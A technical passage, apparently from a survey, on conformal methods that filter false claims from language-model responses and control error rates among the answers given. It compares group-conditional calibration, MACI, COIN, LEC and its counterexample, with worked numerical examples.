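No useful system can guarantee this without making assumptions about the data. Vovk proved a version of this result in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates it for prediction intervals, which must be infinitely wide on average to have such a guarantee. For a filter, the equivalent is a response that is nearly always empty.

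The argument compares two worlds. In the first, responses to x are about as reliable as responses to similar prompts. In the second, every claim in a response to x, or to a tiny set of prompts around it, is false, but everything else is the same, including the detector scores. If the set is small enough, the calibration examples will almost certainly include none of its prompts. The examples will then look the same in both worlds, so the system must treat x the same way in both. In the second world, the guarantee allows the system to keep anything in its response to x at most a fraction α of the time. It must therefore delete the whole response at least 1 − α of the time in the first world too. Since x could be almost any prompt, a 10% target would leave at least 90% of responses empty.

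The second world is far-fetched, and an operator can rule it out by assuming that similar prompts have similar error rates, but a finite set of examples can't confirm that assumption. The argument doesn't apply to a prompt that has a positive probability of its own, an exception that *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) states precisely. If users keep sending the same question in the same words, the operator can label enough responses to that question to calibrate for it alone.

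A weaker requirement is that the limit α hold for every possible group that makes up at least a fraction δ of prompts. The ordinary filter meets this requirement if the operator lowers the target to αδ, because even if all the errors fell in one such group, its error rate would be at most αδ/δ = α. For a 10% limit in every group that makes up at least a tenth of prompts, the overall target would have to be 1%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method does essentially better than this crude one. In tests by Noh and colleagues, the original filter kept about 1% of claims in medical answers and biographies at a 5% target, so a 1% target would leave almost none.

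The demand is so hard to meet because it covers groups that nobody would think to define, such as the prompts on which the filter does worst. As Barber and colleagues note, a patient wants predictions to be accurate for similar patients, not for arbitrary mixtures of dissimilar ones. The operator can therefore list in advance the groups that matter.

### A guarantee for each group on a list

The achievable guarantee is

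P(every kept claim is true | the prompt belongs to G) ≥ 1 − α, for each group G on the list.

If no prompt belongs to two groups, the operator can simply calibrate each group by itself. The rank argument then applies within each group.

Suppose 10 of the 19 biographies in the earlier example are about well-known people, with safe thresholds of 0, 0, 0, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.31, 0.40, 0.52 and 0.61. The other nine are about obscure people, with safe thresholds of 0.35, 0.44, 0.48, 0.55, 0.58, 0.63, 0.75, 0.82 and 0.93. With a 20% target, the single cut was 0.63.

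| | Well-known people | Obscure people |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies with a false claim above the single cut | 0 of 10 | 3 of 9 |
| Separate cut | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Biographies with a false claim above the separate cut | 1 of 10 | 1 of 9 |

If Maria Holm is obscure, a score of 0.66 is now too low to keep the claim about her first paper in her biography. Biographies of well-known people now also include claims that score between 0.52 and 0.63.

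Each group needs enough labelled examples of its own. At a 5% target, 19 biographies were just enough to set a cut, but groups of 10 and 9 are each too small, so the system would have to delete everything. Groups can also overlap, since a question may be about a rare disease, come from a particular website and produce a long response. An operator who calibrated every combination separately would soon run out of examples.

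### A cut that varies with the prompt

Cherian and colleagues avoid splitting the data by fitting one formula for the cut to all the examples at once. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès introduced this method in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023), and Cherian and colleagues adapted it to claims.

1. Describe each prompt and its response by features φ₁ to φ_d. These can be group memberships (1 or 0) or quantities such as the length of the response.
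2. Record the safe threshold Sᵢ of each calibration response, as before.
3. Let the cut be a weighted sum of the features, g(x) = β₁φ₁(x) + … + β_dφ_d(x).
4. Choose the weights that minimise a lopsided penalty. An example with its safe threshold above the cut adds (1 − α)(Sᵢ − g(xᵢ)), and one with its safe threshold below the cut adds α(g(xᵢ) − Sᵢ).
5. Include the new response in the fit. Its safe threshold is unknown, so try every possible value S, refit the weights each time, and use the largest S that is still at or below the fitted cut for the new response.

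The fourth step is quantile regression. If a safe threshold lies above the cut, a false claim survives. With a 10% target, the fit penalizes a safe threshold above the cut nine times as heavily as one the same distance below it, so about a tenth of the safe thresholds end up above the cut. If the features are group memberships, the same proportion holds within every group.

The fifth step turns this description of the data into a guarantee by including the new response in the fit. A formula fitted only to the calibration examples would fit them better than a new case. When the fit includes the new response, all n + 1 examples are treated alike, and exchangeability makes the new one equally likely to be any of those in its group. The chance that its safe threshold lies above the cut is then α. A few examples lie exactly on the fitted cut, which makes the filter slightly too strict unless the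 system breaks these ties at random. With a single constant feature, the method reduces to the ordinary filter with one cut.

The general guarantee covers every weighted sum f of the features:

E[f(X) × (C − (1 − α))] = 0,

where X is the new case and C is 1 if every kept claim is true and 0 otherwise. For a group membership, this fixes the error rate in the group at exactly α. For a quantity such as length, it ensures only that errors have no overall upward or downward trend with length. Medium-length responses could still have more errors than short and long ones.

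The stronger guarantee can also lead a filter to delete more claims. In tests on other prediction tasks, *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) found that the method's prediction sets were much larger than necessary, partly because they had to meet extra conditions. For a filter, larger sets correspond to more deletions.

### Training scores to keep more claims

To recover some of the lost claims, Cherian and colleagues train the detector score, a step they call conditional boosting. They start with four scores: agreement with five further responses, the model's stated confidence, the claim's position in the response, and the probability the model gives to "true" when it must answer true or false. They then adjust the weights of these scores to maximise the number of claims the filter keeps on held-out responses.

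Choosing the weights is difficult because changing them moves the cut as well as the scores. But the fitted cut passes exactly through a few calibration points, usually one for each feature, so it depends only on those points' safe thresholds. The computer can therefore calculate how a small change in the weights would move the cut.

The score also has to be trained to meet the conditional guarantee. In simulated data, a score trained only to meet the average guarantee sometimes gave shorter prediction intervals, but its intervals for the most variable cases were too narrow and very often missed the true value.

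### Reporting a different error rate for each prompt

Even with a good score, the filter can leave little text when the target is strict. The third step therefore lets the target error rate α(x) vary with the prompt and reports it to the user. To set this rate in the medical test, Cherian and colleagues ran the filter on separate examples at 50 targets. For each response, they found the strictest target at which the filter kept at least 70% of the claims, both at that target and at every looser one. They then fitted a formula to predict this target from the features, and limited its output to between 10% and 50%.

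To calibrate the cut, they used each example's own α(xᵢ) in the penalty. They also added a feature for each five-point band of targets, so that the guarantee would hold within each band. For instance, of the responses reported as 60% to 65% likely to be free of errors, between 60% and 65% should be error-free. Without such features, only the average error rate has to match the average reported rate. In a simulation with a single constant feature, the reported figures were unrelated to the true rates.

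The ordinary guarantee no longer holds if a user picks a target after seeing a claim's p-score. Here, a rule fixed on separate data sets the target, and the calibration accounts for that rule.

### The tests on medical answers and biographies

The medical test, from 2024, used about 4,300 health questions answered by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers used 1,421 of them to train the score and the target, then randomly split the rest 100 times into 2,354 questions for calibration and 500 for testing. At a fixed 10% target, the new filter with the trained score kept 39% of claims, up from 24% for the original filter with its agreement score. With targets that varied by prompt, most responses kept at least 70% of their claims. The reported chance of an error-free response then ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the observed rate.

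For a question about how often a shingles vaccine is required, the original filter deleted nearly all of the response at a 10% target. The new filter lowered the reported chance from 90% to 63%, which let it keep almost all of the response, including the recommended age and the interval between doses.

These results depend on weak labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged whether a reference answer supported each claim, and a language model wrote many of the reference answers. The percentages therefore measure agreement with those answers more than medical accuracy.

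For the second test, the same model wrote biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. The detector scores separated true claims from false ones less well here, so Cherian and colleagues counted a biography as an error only if it kept more than three false claims. The original filter's error rate varied with how often the person's page was viewed. The new filter held the rate close to the target at every level of popularity by keeping more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones.

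That success was partly empirical. No theorem guaranteed the rate within each popularity group, because the features were only the number of page views, its square and its cube, with no separate feature for any group. The evidence is also thinnest for people with fewer than 100 views a month, who made up 1.5% of the data, or roughly 38 of the 2,500 biographies in each test.

### Multiplying the scores within a response

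A different rule for deleting claims can also keep more of them. In Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference, or MACI, Noh and colleagues ask three open models, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3, how likely each claim is to be true. The detector score is a weighted average of the three answers,

p(c) = w₁p₁(c) + w₂p₂(c) + w₃p₃(c),

with weights chosen to let through as few false claims as possible while keeping most true ones. The system then sorts the claims in a response from the highest score to the lowest and multiplies the scores as it goes down the list. It keeps the first k claims, where k is the largest number for which

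p(c₁) × p(c₂) × … × p(c_k) ≥ τ.

With Maria Holm's five scores, the running products are 0.97, 0.88, 0.74, 0.49 and 0.20, so a threshold τ of 0.45 keeps the first four claims. If the scores were exact probabilities and errors were independent, the product would be the chance that all the kept claims are true, and each response would have a similar risk of error. The guarantee holds without either condition, because calibration sets τ from labelled responses and the usual rank argument applies.

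One confident mistake does less damage under the product rule. Suppose a false claim scores 0.93 and ranks tenth in a long biography, behind nine claims that score 0.95. The original filter needs a cut of 0.93 to remove it, while the product rule removes it with any τ above 0.95⁹ × 0.93, or 0.59. A cut of 0.93 would also delete both claims from a short response in which each scores 0.80, but the product rule with τ at 0.6 can keep them because their product is 0.64.

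In their appendix, Noh and colleagues describe a somewhat different calculation that uses 1 − p and starts from the least confident claims. The guarantee also covers this version, as long as a stricter threshold never adds claims. However, the argument that the rule keeps as many claims as possible applies to the product above.

MACI was tested on 2,000 responses from each of three collections, with 1,500 used for calibration and 500 for testing, and the experiment was repeated 30 times. The table gives the share of claims kept on two of the collections. All three methods had average error rates within two percentage points of the target.

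| Responses | Target error rate | Original filter | Cherian and colleagues, fixed target | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 20% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| Medical answers | 10% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| Medical answers | 5% | 1% | 18% | 30% |
| Biographies | 20% | 2% | 19% | 43% |
| Biographies | 10% | 1% | 11% | 25% |
| Biographies | 5% | 1% | 6% | 13% |

In the third collection, experts from 32 fields wrote the questions and checked the claims. With a target error rate of 20%, MACI kept 45% of claims, compared with 18% for the method of Cherian and colleagues and 13% for the original filter. However, the other two methods had error rates of 15% and 9%, so part of MACI's advantage comes from making more of the errors that the target allows.

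The figures for the original filter call for some caution. On medical answers from the same collection, with the same 10% target, Cherian and colleagues found that it kept 24% of claims, while Noh and colleagues found 2%. Differences in how the two teams handled tied scores could explain some of this gap. Their figures for the newer method of Cherian and colleagues, 39% and 31%, are much closer, so the comparison between that method and MACI is more trustworthy.

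Most of MACI's advantage over the method of Cherian and colleagues seems to come from the product rule. When Noh and colleagues used the same agreement score for both methods, MACI kept 36% to 49% of medical claims at a 10% target, compared with 22% to 41% for the other method. Switching MACI to the average of three models added at most five percentage points in any group, but it saved time because rating claims once takes less computation than generating and comparing extra responses. Filtering 500 biographies took 10 minutes, compared with 27 for Cherian and colleagues' method.

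### What MACI guarantees for each group

MACI calibrates a separate τ for each group, so its guarantee is exact for every group on the list but doesn't cover other groups. The published algorithm weakens this guarantee slightly because it leaves out the + 1 in the rank used in the proof, ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where m is the number of examples in a group. With 500 examples in a group and a 10% target, the limit on the error rate becomes 10.2%.

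On medical answers with a 20% target, MACI's error rate was 20% or 21% whether users wanted information, an interpretation of symptoms or advice on what to do. The rates for Cherian and colleagues' method were 24%, 16% and 15%. Noh and colleagues attribute these uneven rates to that method's weighted sum of features, which they consider too simple to capture such groups. But the operator could add membership of each group as a feature, and the theorem would then cover those groups. When Rubashevskii and colleagues did this with their eight categories of text, the error rates in all eight were between 17% and 20% for a 20% target. The uneven rates in the medical test therefore reflect the choice of features more than the form of the method.

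MACI works less well with many groups. When Noh and colleagues divided the responses into 24 groups, the error rates were close to the target on average but varied widely between repeated runs. If 1,500 calibration responses are spread evenly over 24 groups, each group has about 62. By the Beta formula, a group's true error rate then has a standard deviation of nearly 4 percentage points at a 10% target. Merging the groups into eight clusters with similar scores made the rates steadier, but the guarantee for each original group became approximate. Each group's error limit loosens by the largest difference between its score distribution and its cluster's.

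Methods with stronger guarantees keep fewer claims. Noh and colleagues also tried a method that controls the error rate within each group and each range of thresholds simultaneously. On biographies, with a target error rate of 10%, it kept 1% to 3% of claims, while MACI kept 23% to 28%.

### Rescaling scores without a list of groups

All the group guarantees require someone to define the groups. Rubashevskii and colleagues instead train a small neural network on examples to recognize which prompts are hard. Their score u(c) measures doubt about claim c, so a lower score means the claim is more likely to be true. Let V be the lowest score of any false claim in a response. Every claim in that response with a score below V is true.

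The network reads a numerical summary of the prompt and predicts τ̂(x), a level of doubt that V should exceed with probability 1 − α. The system keeps claim c if

u(c)/τ̂(x) ≤ q,

where q is the k-th largest value of Vᵢ/τ̂(xᵢ) in a second set of labelled examples, with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. If q is 0.9 and the network predicts 0.8 for one prompt and 0.4 for another, the system keeps claims with a doubt of up to 0.72 for the first and 0.36 for the second.

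Dividing by a fixed function leaves the examples exchangeable, so the guarantee on the average error rate holds exactly even if the network predicts badly. The error rate for each kind of question is only approximately right, and how close it is depends on the network.

The test covered eight categories, including inventions, cities and books, with 300 responses per category from each model. GPT-4o labelled the claims. The researchers used 30% of the responses to train the network, 40% to set q and 30% for testing, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The table shows how far the average error rate in a category was from the 20% target, in percentage points.

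| Model | One cut for all | Rescaled scores | Separate cut per category | Cherian and colleagues, with categories as features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.60 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 1.63 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6.45 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 2.12 |

The network never saw the category labels, so it recovered most of the benefit of separate cuts without anyone defining groups.

But each figure is an average over 100 splits, and an operator calibrates only once. With rescaling, the measured error rate in a category had a standard deviation of about 6 points between splits, compared with about 4 for a single cut. Each category had only about 90 test responses, so chance variation in the test accounts for roughly 4 points in both cases. The rest of the variation under rescaling, about another 4 points, comes mainly from the network and q. For Mistral, a rough calculation therefore suggests that a single calibration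 would typically miss the target in a category by about 4 points with either method. For Gemma, rescaling would reduce the typical miss from about 7 points to about 4.

Rescaling also saved very few additional claims. It kept an average of 3.73 claims per response for Mistral, compared with 3.66 using one cut, and 4.82 compared with 4.64 for Gemma. In both cases the filter removed 80% to 90% of claims in most categories. Rescaling removed more claims about artworks and fewer about inventions, but the total hardly changed. Unlike MACI, which changes how much text survives, it mainly changes which questions the surviving text belongs to.

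### Is a 63% promise worth making?

A reader may be told that a response about a vaccine has a 63% chance of being free of errors, which leaves a 37% chance that it contains one. Noh and colleagues consider error rates that vary between responses unsuitable for medicine and law, where users need a fixed limit. They also compared the two methods on biographies, setting the varying targets so that the method of Cherian and colleagues kept about as many claims as MACI (26% against 28%). With the method of Cherian and colleagues, 72% of responses were free of errors, compared with 90% with MACI.

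Cherian and colleagues compare the chance they report to a weather forecast. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain is useful if it rains on 70% of such days, even though it doesn't guarantee rain. An empty response meets a 10% error target, but the user learns nothing about vaccines from it.

By Chow's rule, a response with a 37% risk of error is worth showing only if an error would be less than 1/0.37, or about 2.7, times as bad as no response. Someone planning a question for their doctor might accept that risk, but someone choosing a date for a second dose probably shouldn't. Users can make this decision for themselves only if the system reports the risk. Showing the response with its risk is therefore better than giving an empty answer, provided that users see the figure and understand it, which depends partly on how the system words it.

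The figure is also easy to misread. It applies to the whole response, so single claims seem less reliable than they are, and the user still can't tell which ones to doubt. The 63% is an average over prompts with similar reported figures, because no method can certify the rate for one question about shingles.

The comparison with MACI shows that some guarantees are low because the filter is weak, and that a better filter can keep as much text at a lower risk. A better filter doesn't remove the trade-off between keeping text and reducing risk, since MACI deleted half of the medical claims at a 10% target. Reporting the risk also can't satisfy an institution with a fixed limit when the risk exceeds that limit. In the medical test, no response had a reported chance of being correct above 85%, so a clinic that required 90% would have had to reject all of those fuller responses and use the fixed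 target, which kept 39% of the claims.

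## Controlling the share of errors among the answers given

The filters described so far limit the chance that a response keeps any false claim. When a system gives or withholds whole answers, users instead notice what share of the answers they receive are wrong. This share is harder to control because a stricter threshold can raise it. Suppose an operator grades a model's answers to 1,000 questions and tries three thresholds.

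| Threshold | Answers given | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers given | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 48 | 12% | 4.8% |
| 0.7 | 200 | 14 | 7% | 1.4% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 8 | 16% | 0.8% |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 removes six wrong answers and 144 right ones, so the error rate more than doubles. This can happen whenever a detector gives its highest scores to some confident errors, as semantic entropy did in the tests by Phillips and colleagues.

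Response-level error can't rise in this way, since deleting a claim never makes a correct response false. The proof of conformal risk control requires that the error never rise as more claims are deleted, so it doesn't cover the error rate among answers.

### A binomial bound on the answers given

One way round the problem is to look only at the labelled examples that the system would answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, did this for image classifiers. If the examples are independent and the threshold is fixed in advance, the m examples that pass it are independent draws from the questions the system would answer. The number of errors among them, w, then follows a binomial distribution whose parameter is the rate we want to know. The upper bound b on that rate is the solution of

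Σ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j from 0 to w.

In words, b is the error rate at which w or fewer errors would have a probability of only δ.

At the threshold of 0.7, the system answers 200 examples and gets 14 wrong. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of 14 or fewer errors would be 9.3%. Because this chance is below δ = 10%, the bound b is below 10%, at about 9.9%, and the threshold meets a 10% target. One more error would raise the bound to 10.5%, and the threshold would miss the target.

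This covers one threshold, but the operator wants the threshold that lets the model answer the most questions. Geifman and El-Yaniv sort the examples by score and test the middle score as a threshold. If it passes, they try a more permissive threshold, and if it fails, a stricter one, halving the remaining range each time. For 1,000 examples this takes ten tests, so each uses δ/10. A threshold that yields 200 answers can then pass with at most ten errors, instead of 14.

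Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the search to a classifier that was wrong on 6.5% of small photographs, using about 5,000 labelled images and δ = 0.1%. With a target error rate of 1%, the classifier labelled 79% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong. With a 5% target, it labelled 96%.

Their proof has a gap, however. They treat each tested threshold as fixed in advance, but every threshold after the first depends on the results of earlier tests on the same examples. Dividing δ by ten doesn't fully account for this dependence. An operator can avoid the problem by using separate data to choose a short list of thresholds and dividing δ by the length of the list.

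### Rates that are easier to control

Some methods for language models, such as the conformal abstention method of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, instead limit the chance that the model answers and is wrong (the last column of the table). Each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, and raising the threshold can remove wrong answers but can't add any. This rate therefore can't rise with the threshold, so conformal risk control applies directly. To get a limit on the error rate among answers, the operator has to divide by the answer rate, which is unknown until the threshold has been set.

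Nie and colleagues' FACTTEST method sets the threshold using only wrong answers, so the threshold does not depend on how often the model is right. With 100 wrong calibration answers and both α and δ at 10%, at most five of them may score above the threshold. If 10% of wrong answers in general scored above it, the probability that five or fewer of the 100 would do so is 5.8%. For six or fewer, the probability is 11.7%, which exceeds δ.

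Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, fix the answer rate first, which requires no labels, and then estimate how many of the answers are right. If c of n calibration answers are right, and a of those c pass the threshold, their lower bound for an answer rate r is

P(right | answered) ≥ [a/(c + 1)] × (c/n) / [r + 1/(n + 1)].

Suppose 600 of 999 calibration answers are right, the system answers half the questions, and 450 of the 500 answers that pass are right. The formula gives 89.8%, very close to the observed 90%. It leaves almost no margin for sampling error because it treats c/n, the model's accuracy on the calibration set, as its true accuracy. The binomial bound for the same 500 answers is about 88% at 90% confidence. The formula is a fair estimate if the operator chose the answer rate r beforehand, but an operator who tries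 several rates and keeps the one with the best figure will tend to pick one whose figure is too high by chance.

The more useful part of that study is its detector score, which measures how strongly the layers thought to store facts change the model's internal representation of the text, how far they rotate it, and whether the result resembles the representations behind correct answers. With Google's Gemma 3 4B, the score's AUROC on six datasets ranged from 0.71 to 0.86, 1 to 16 points above the best of eight rival scores. But Xu and colleagues trained their score on labelled answers, an advantage the rival scores in this comparison lacked.

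### Confidence bounds for language models

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) returns to the rate that users see and applies the binomial bound to language models. It calculates b for each candidate threshold at the full confidence level 1 − δ. Among the thresholds where b is no higher than the target, it picks the one that lets the model answer the most questions. The operator can replace the binomial calculation with a simpler formula such as Hoeffding's, which is faster to compute but gives a looser bound.

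Because this error rate can rise as the threshold rises, a search over many thresholds needs a correction like those in Learn then Test. The table shows how many errors each rule allows among 200 answers, with a 10% target and δ = 10%.

| Rule | Errors allowed among 200 answers |
|---|---|
| Binomial bound, one threshold fixed in advance | 14 |
| Geifman and El-Yaniv's search over 1,000 examples | 10 |
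| Binomial bound, 20 thresholds, δ divided by 20 | 9 |
| Hoeffding's bound, one threshold fixed in advance | 4 |

Hoeffding's bound allows fewer errors for a single threshold than the binomial bound does for 20.

### Selecting answers from a batch

When many questions arrive together, the system can choose which answers to give after seeing all their scores. *COIN* describes an earlier method of this kind, conformal alignment, which trains a predictor of correctness and uses it as the detector score. Each new answer then gets a conformal p-value:

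p = (1 + number of wrong calibration answers that score at least as high)/(n + 1).

By the rank argument, the chance that a new answer is wrong and has a p-value of at most t is no more than t. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard way to handle many tests at once, sorts the m answers in the batch from lowest to highest p-value. It then finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m and gives the first k answers.

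Suppose there are 999 calibration answers, a batch of 200 questions and a 10% target. If exactly 100 of the new answers have p-values of 0.05 or less, the system can give all 100, because 0.10 × 100/200 = 0.05. On average, at most 200 × 0.05 = 10 answers in a batch are wrong and have p-values that low, which is 10% of the 100 given. Unlike conformal abstention, this procedure can divide the chance of answering and being wrong by the answer rate, because the answer rate can be computed from the batch.

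The guarantee limits the false discovery rate, which is the average over batches of the fraction of given answers that are wrong. The p-values depend on one another because they share a calibration set, and the guarantee holds only if this dependence does not push the rate above the limit. A batch with no answers counts as 0, so a system that gives no answers in nine batches out of ten and a single wrong one in the tenth has a false discovery rate of 10%, although every answer it gives is wrong. For a batch of one question, the false discovery rate is the chance that the system answers and is wrong. The guarantee is therefore most informative about the errors users see when batches are large and the system answers a fair number of questions in each.

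Wang and colleagues object that conformal alignment compares every new answer with the whole calibration set and rejects many correct answers. Rejecting correct answers is the more serious problem, because a sorted list makes the comparison quick. In their tests on two question-answering datasets and one dataset of questions about images, COIN kept significantly more correct answers than conformal alignment. Li and colleagues instead use conformal p-values to combine several detector scores for the same answer.

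### The linear form

An operator content with a limit on the average over calibration sets might hope to answer more questions than confidence bounds allow. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, tried to achieve this by removing the fraction from the error rate. Let A be 1 if the system answers and 0 if not, and let W be 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 if right. As long as the system sometimes answers,

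P(W = 1 | A = 1) = E[WA]/E[A] ≤ α exactly when E[(W − α)A] ≤ 0.

Multiplying both sides by E[A] and collecting the terms turns one into the other. With a 10% target, each wrong answer adds 0.9 to the total, each right answer subtracts 0.1, and each abstention adds nothing. In the opening example, the total is 14 × 0.9 − 186 × 0.1 = −6 at the threshold of 0.7, and 8 × 0.9 − 42 × 0.1 = +3 at 0.9.

The LEC rule picks the most permissive threshold at which the total over the calibration examples is at most −1. The −1 leaves room for the new question, which can add at most 1 − α to the total. With a 10% target and 200 answers, the rule allows up to 19 errors, while the binomial bound allows 14. The paper proves that the resulting error rate, averaged over calibration sets, is at most α if the examples are exchangeable.

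### A counterexample

The theorem is false. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *LEC*, gives a counterexample in which the rule exceeds its target. The detector scores there are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and whether an answer is right depends only on its score.

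| Detector score | Share of questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 10% | all right |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 10% | all wrong |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 40% | all right |
| Below 0.4 | 40% | all wrong |

With a 20% error target, a threshold is safe if the system answers at most 12.5% of questions, or between 50% and 62.5%. The operator has 25 calibration examples, which can fall into the four bands in 3,276 ways. Wang and colleagues added up the exact results for all of them. The rule answers 26.0% of questions on average, and 20.8% of its answers are wrong.

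The excess is small, but it can't be due to chance because the calculation is exact. The original proof assumes that, at the chosen threshold, a new question has the same expected loss as the average of all the examples, including those used for calibration. But the operator chose the threshold because the calibration examples did well there. If the sample contains few answers from the lowest band, the rule sets the threshold too far into that band. In a monotone problem, comparing the chosen threshold with the more permissive one that someone who knew all the labels would choose would repair this step. That doesn't work here because the loss can rise or fall as the threshold is loosened.

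Lin and Dong (2026) had already noted that the usual proof doesn't cover this loss. Their method, in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, requires the calibration average of (W − α)A to be low enough at the chosen threshold and at every stricter one on the list. The list must leave out thresholds so strict that the system answers almost nothing, because the average there is too close to 0 to meet the condition. The method is guaranteed to meet the target only in the limit of a very large calibration set.

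### Dividing the slack by the answer rate

The linear form also makes small errors in a guarantee costly. If a proof shows only that E[(W − α)A] is at most some slack β, then dividing by the answer rate r gives

error rate among answers ≤ α + β/r.

In the counterexample, dividing the expected value of 0.00208 by the answer rate of 0.26 gives an excess of 0.8 percentage points. A slack of 0.005 adds about 0.6 points if the system answers 80% of questions, but 5 points if it answers 10%. The results in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* leave such a slack, whose size depends on how much one example can change the threshold, so they are weakest for systems that answer the fewest questions.

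The same division makes a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ different from a limit on the average. Wang and colleagues describe a model that is wrong on 40% of questions, with a useless detector and a target error rate of 20%. The system answers only if all 20 labelled answers in a test sample are correct, which happens about once in 27,000 samples. The guarantee holds for nearly every sample because the system nearly always abstains, yet 40% of the answers it does give are wrong. Passing a test with δ = 5% therefore doesn't make the threshold 95% likely to be good, because that likelihood also depends on how often bad thresholds are tested.

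### What the repair requires

To repair LEC, Wang and colleagues first use separate labelled data to find a safe threshold, called an anchor, with a known reserve. The reserve is the anchor's answer rate multiplied by the gap between its error rate and the target. The operator can then use a second labelled set to relax the threshold, but only by a limited number of examples.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the anchor for Qwen2.5 32B answered 67% of questions with a 5.4% error rate. At a 20% target, its reserve was 0.67 × (0.20 − 0.054), or about 0.098, and an allowance for sampling error reduced this to 0.082. With 2,738 examples in the second set, the threshold could move past at most 279 of them. A new question lands in that range with a probability of at most 279/2,739, or 10.2%. Each wrong answer adds 0.8 to the loss, so even if every answer in that range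 were wrong, the expected loss would rise by at most 0.102 × 0.8 = 0.082, which the reserve covers. Only 23% of the added answers were actually wrong, so the worst-case assumption is very conservative.

The guarantee is that, with probability 1 − δ over the data used to find the anchor, the error rate averaged over possible second sets meets the target. It does not cover the particular threshold the operator obtains, whereas the guarantee from a binomial test does.

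### How many answers each method gives

The same study allows a direct comparison because it includes a version of Learn then Test. This version chooses 20 thresholds from separate data and applies an exact binomial test to each at level δ/20, with δ = 5%. The table shows the answer rates for Qwen2.5 32B, averaged over 100 random splits, with the measured error rate among answers in brackets. The repair column shows the less conservative of the repair's two versions. The repair and the binomial tests used the same labels, while LEC used about two fifths as many.

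| Questions | Target | LEC | Repair | Binomial tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 5% | 66% (5.0%) | 40% (1.6%) | 59% (3.6%) |
| CommonsenseQA | 10% | 85% (9.9%) | 58% (3.6%) | 79% (8.1%) |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 100% (16.0%) | 78% (7.8%) | 100% (16.0%) |
| TriviaQA | 5% | 8% (6.3%) | none | none |
| TriviaQA | 10% | 39% (10.2%) | none | 29% (7.6%) |
| TriviaQA | 20% | 64% (20.2%) | 39% (10.4%) | 58% (16.9%) |

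The models answered more questions with the binomial tests than with the repair in 51 of the 60 combinations of model, dataset and target. In three combinations, they answered no questions with either method. In the other six, all on a set of science exam questions, they answered about a quarter of a percentage point more of the questions with the repair. The binomial tests also give a more useful guarantee, so an operator currently has little reason to choose the repair.

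LEC answers the most questions, but its measured error rate was above the target in 21 of the 60 combinations. Most of the overshoots were small enough to be due to chance. The largest came where LEC answered the smallest share of questions, as dividing by the answer rate would suggest. With a 5% target on TriviaQA, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 answered 2.6% of questions, and 7.3% of those answers were wrong. The *LEC* paper reports that the method answers 9% more TriviaQA questions than confidence-bound methods. Some of that gain comes from LEC's weaker guarantee, which it doesn't always meet.

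Lin and Dong tested their method on other data with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. With a target error rate of 15%, it answered 46% of questions in a set of conversations and 59% in a medical exam, with error rates of 14.3% and 13.8%. The shares answered were 6 and 7 percentage points higher than those of a method based on Hoeffding's bound. That method is a weak baseline, since the exact binomial calculation would have closed part of the gap.

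Even the binomial tests withhold many correct answers. Qwen2.5 32B was wrong on 39% of the trivia questions, so with a perfect detector it could answer up to 68% of them at a target error rate of 10%, but the tests certified only 29%.

### False claims within a response

The false-claim share has the same difficulty within a single response. Suppose the only false claim in Maria Holm's biography were her nationality, which scores 0.91, and the other four claims were true. Keeping all five claims gives a share of 20%. Raising the threshold removes the lower-scoring true claims first, so the share climbs to 25%, then 33%, then 50%. It falls to 0 only when the nationality is removed too.

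A simple remedy replaces each response's share of errors with the highest share at that threshold or any stricter one. This loss never rises as the threshold gets stricter, so conformal risk control applies with its full guarantee. But in the altered biography, the loss would be 50% at every threshold that keeps the nationality, even when the true share is 20%. The operator would therefore have to delete more claims than the target requires.

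Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, take the average first and the worst case second. Their rule starts from the strictest threshold and relaxes it for as long as

(L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ(t) is the false-claim share of calibration response i at threshold t. It stops at the first failure. Responses whose shares peak at different thresholds partly cancel out in the average, so the rule can keep more claims than the simple remedy.

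They tested it on the medical answers by GPT-3.5 Turbo that Cherian and colleagues had labelled, using 70% of the data for calibration and targets from 0.5% to 10%. Over 25 random splits, the average share of false claims stayed at or below every target. The rule kept at least as many true claims as the simple remedy and Learn then Test, and often many more. Learn then Test was at a disadvantage because its guarantee is stronger and holds with a chosen probability over calibration sets.

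The theorem behind the rule doesn't cover this experiment. It limits the expected loss to α + Kε, where ε measures how far the threshold moves when one example changes, and K is the most the loss can change per unit of threshold. The share of false claims jumps whenever the threshold passes a claim's score, so no finite K exists. In the altered biography, for example, the share jumps from 33% to 50% at a single threshold. Prinster and colleagues note that the smoothness their theorem needs depends on the data, and the operator can't enforce it. The result on medical answers is good evidence that the rule works there, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

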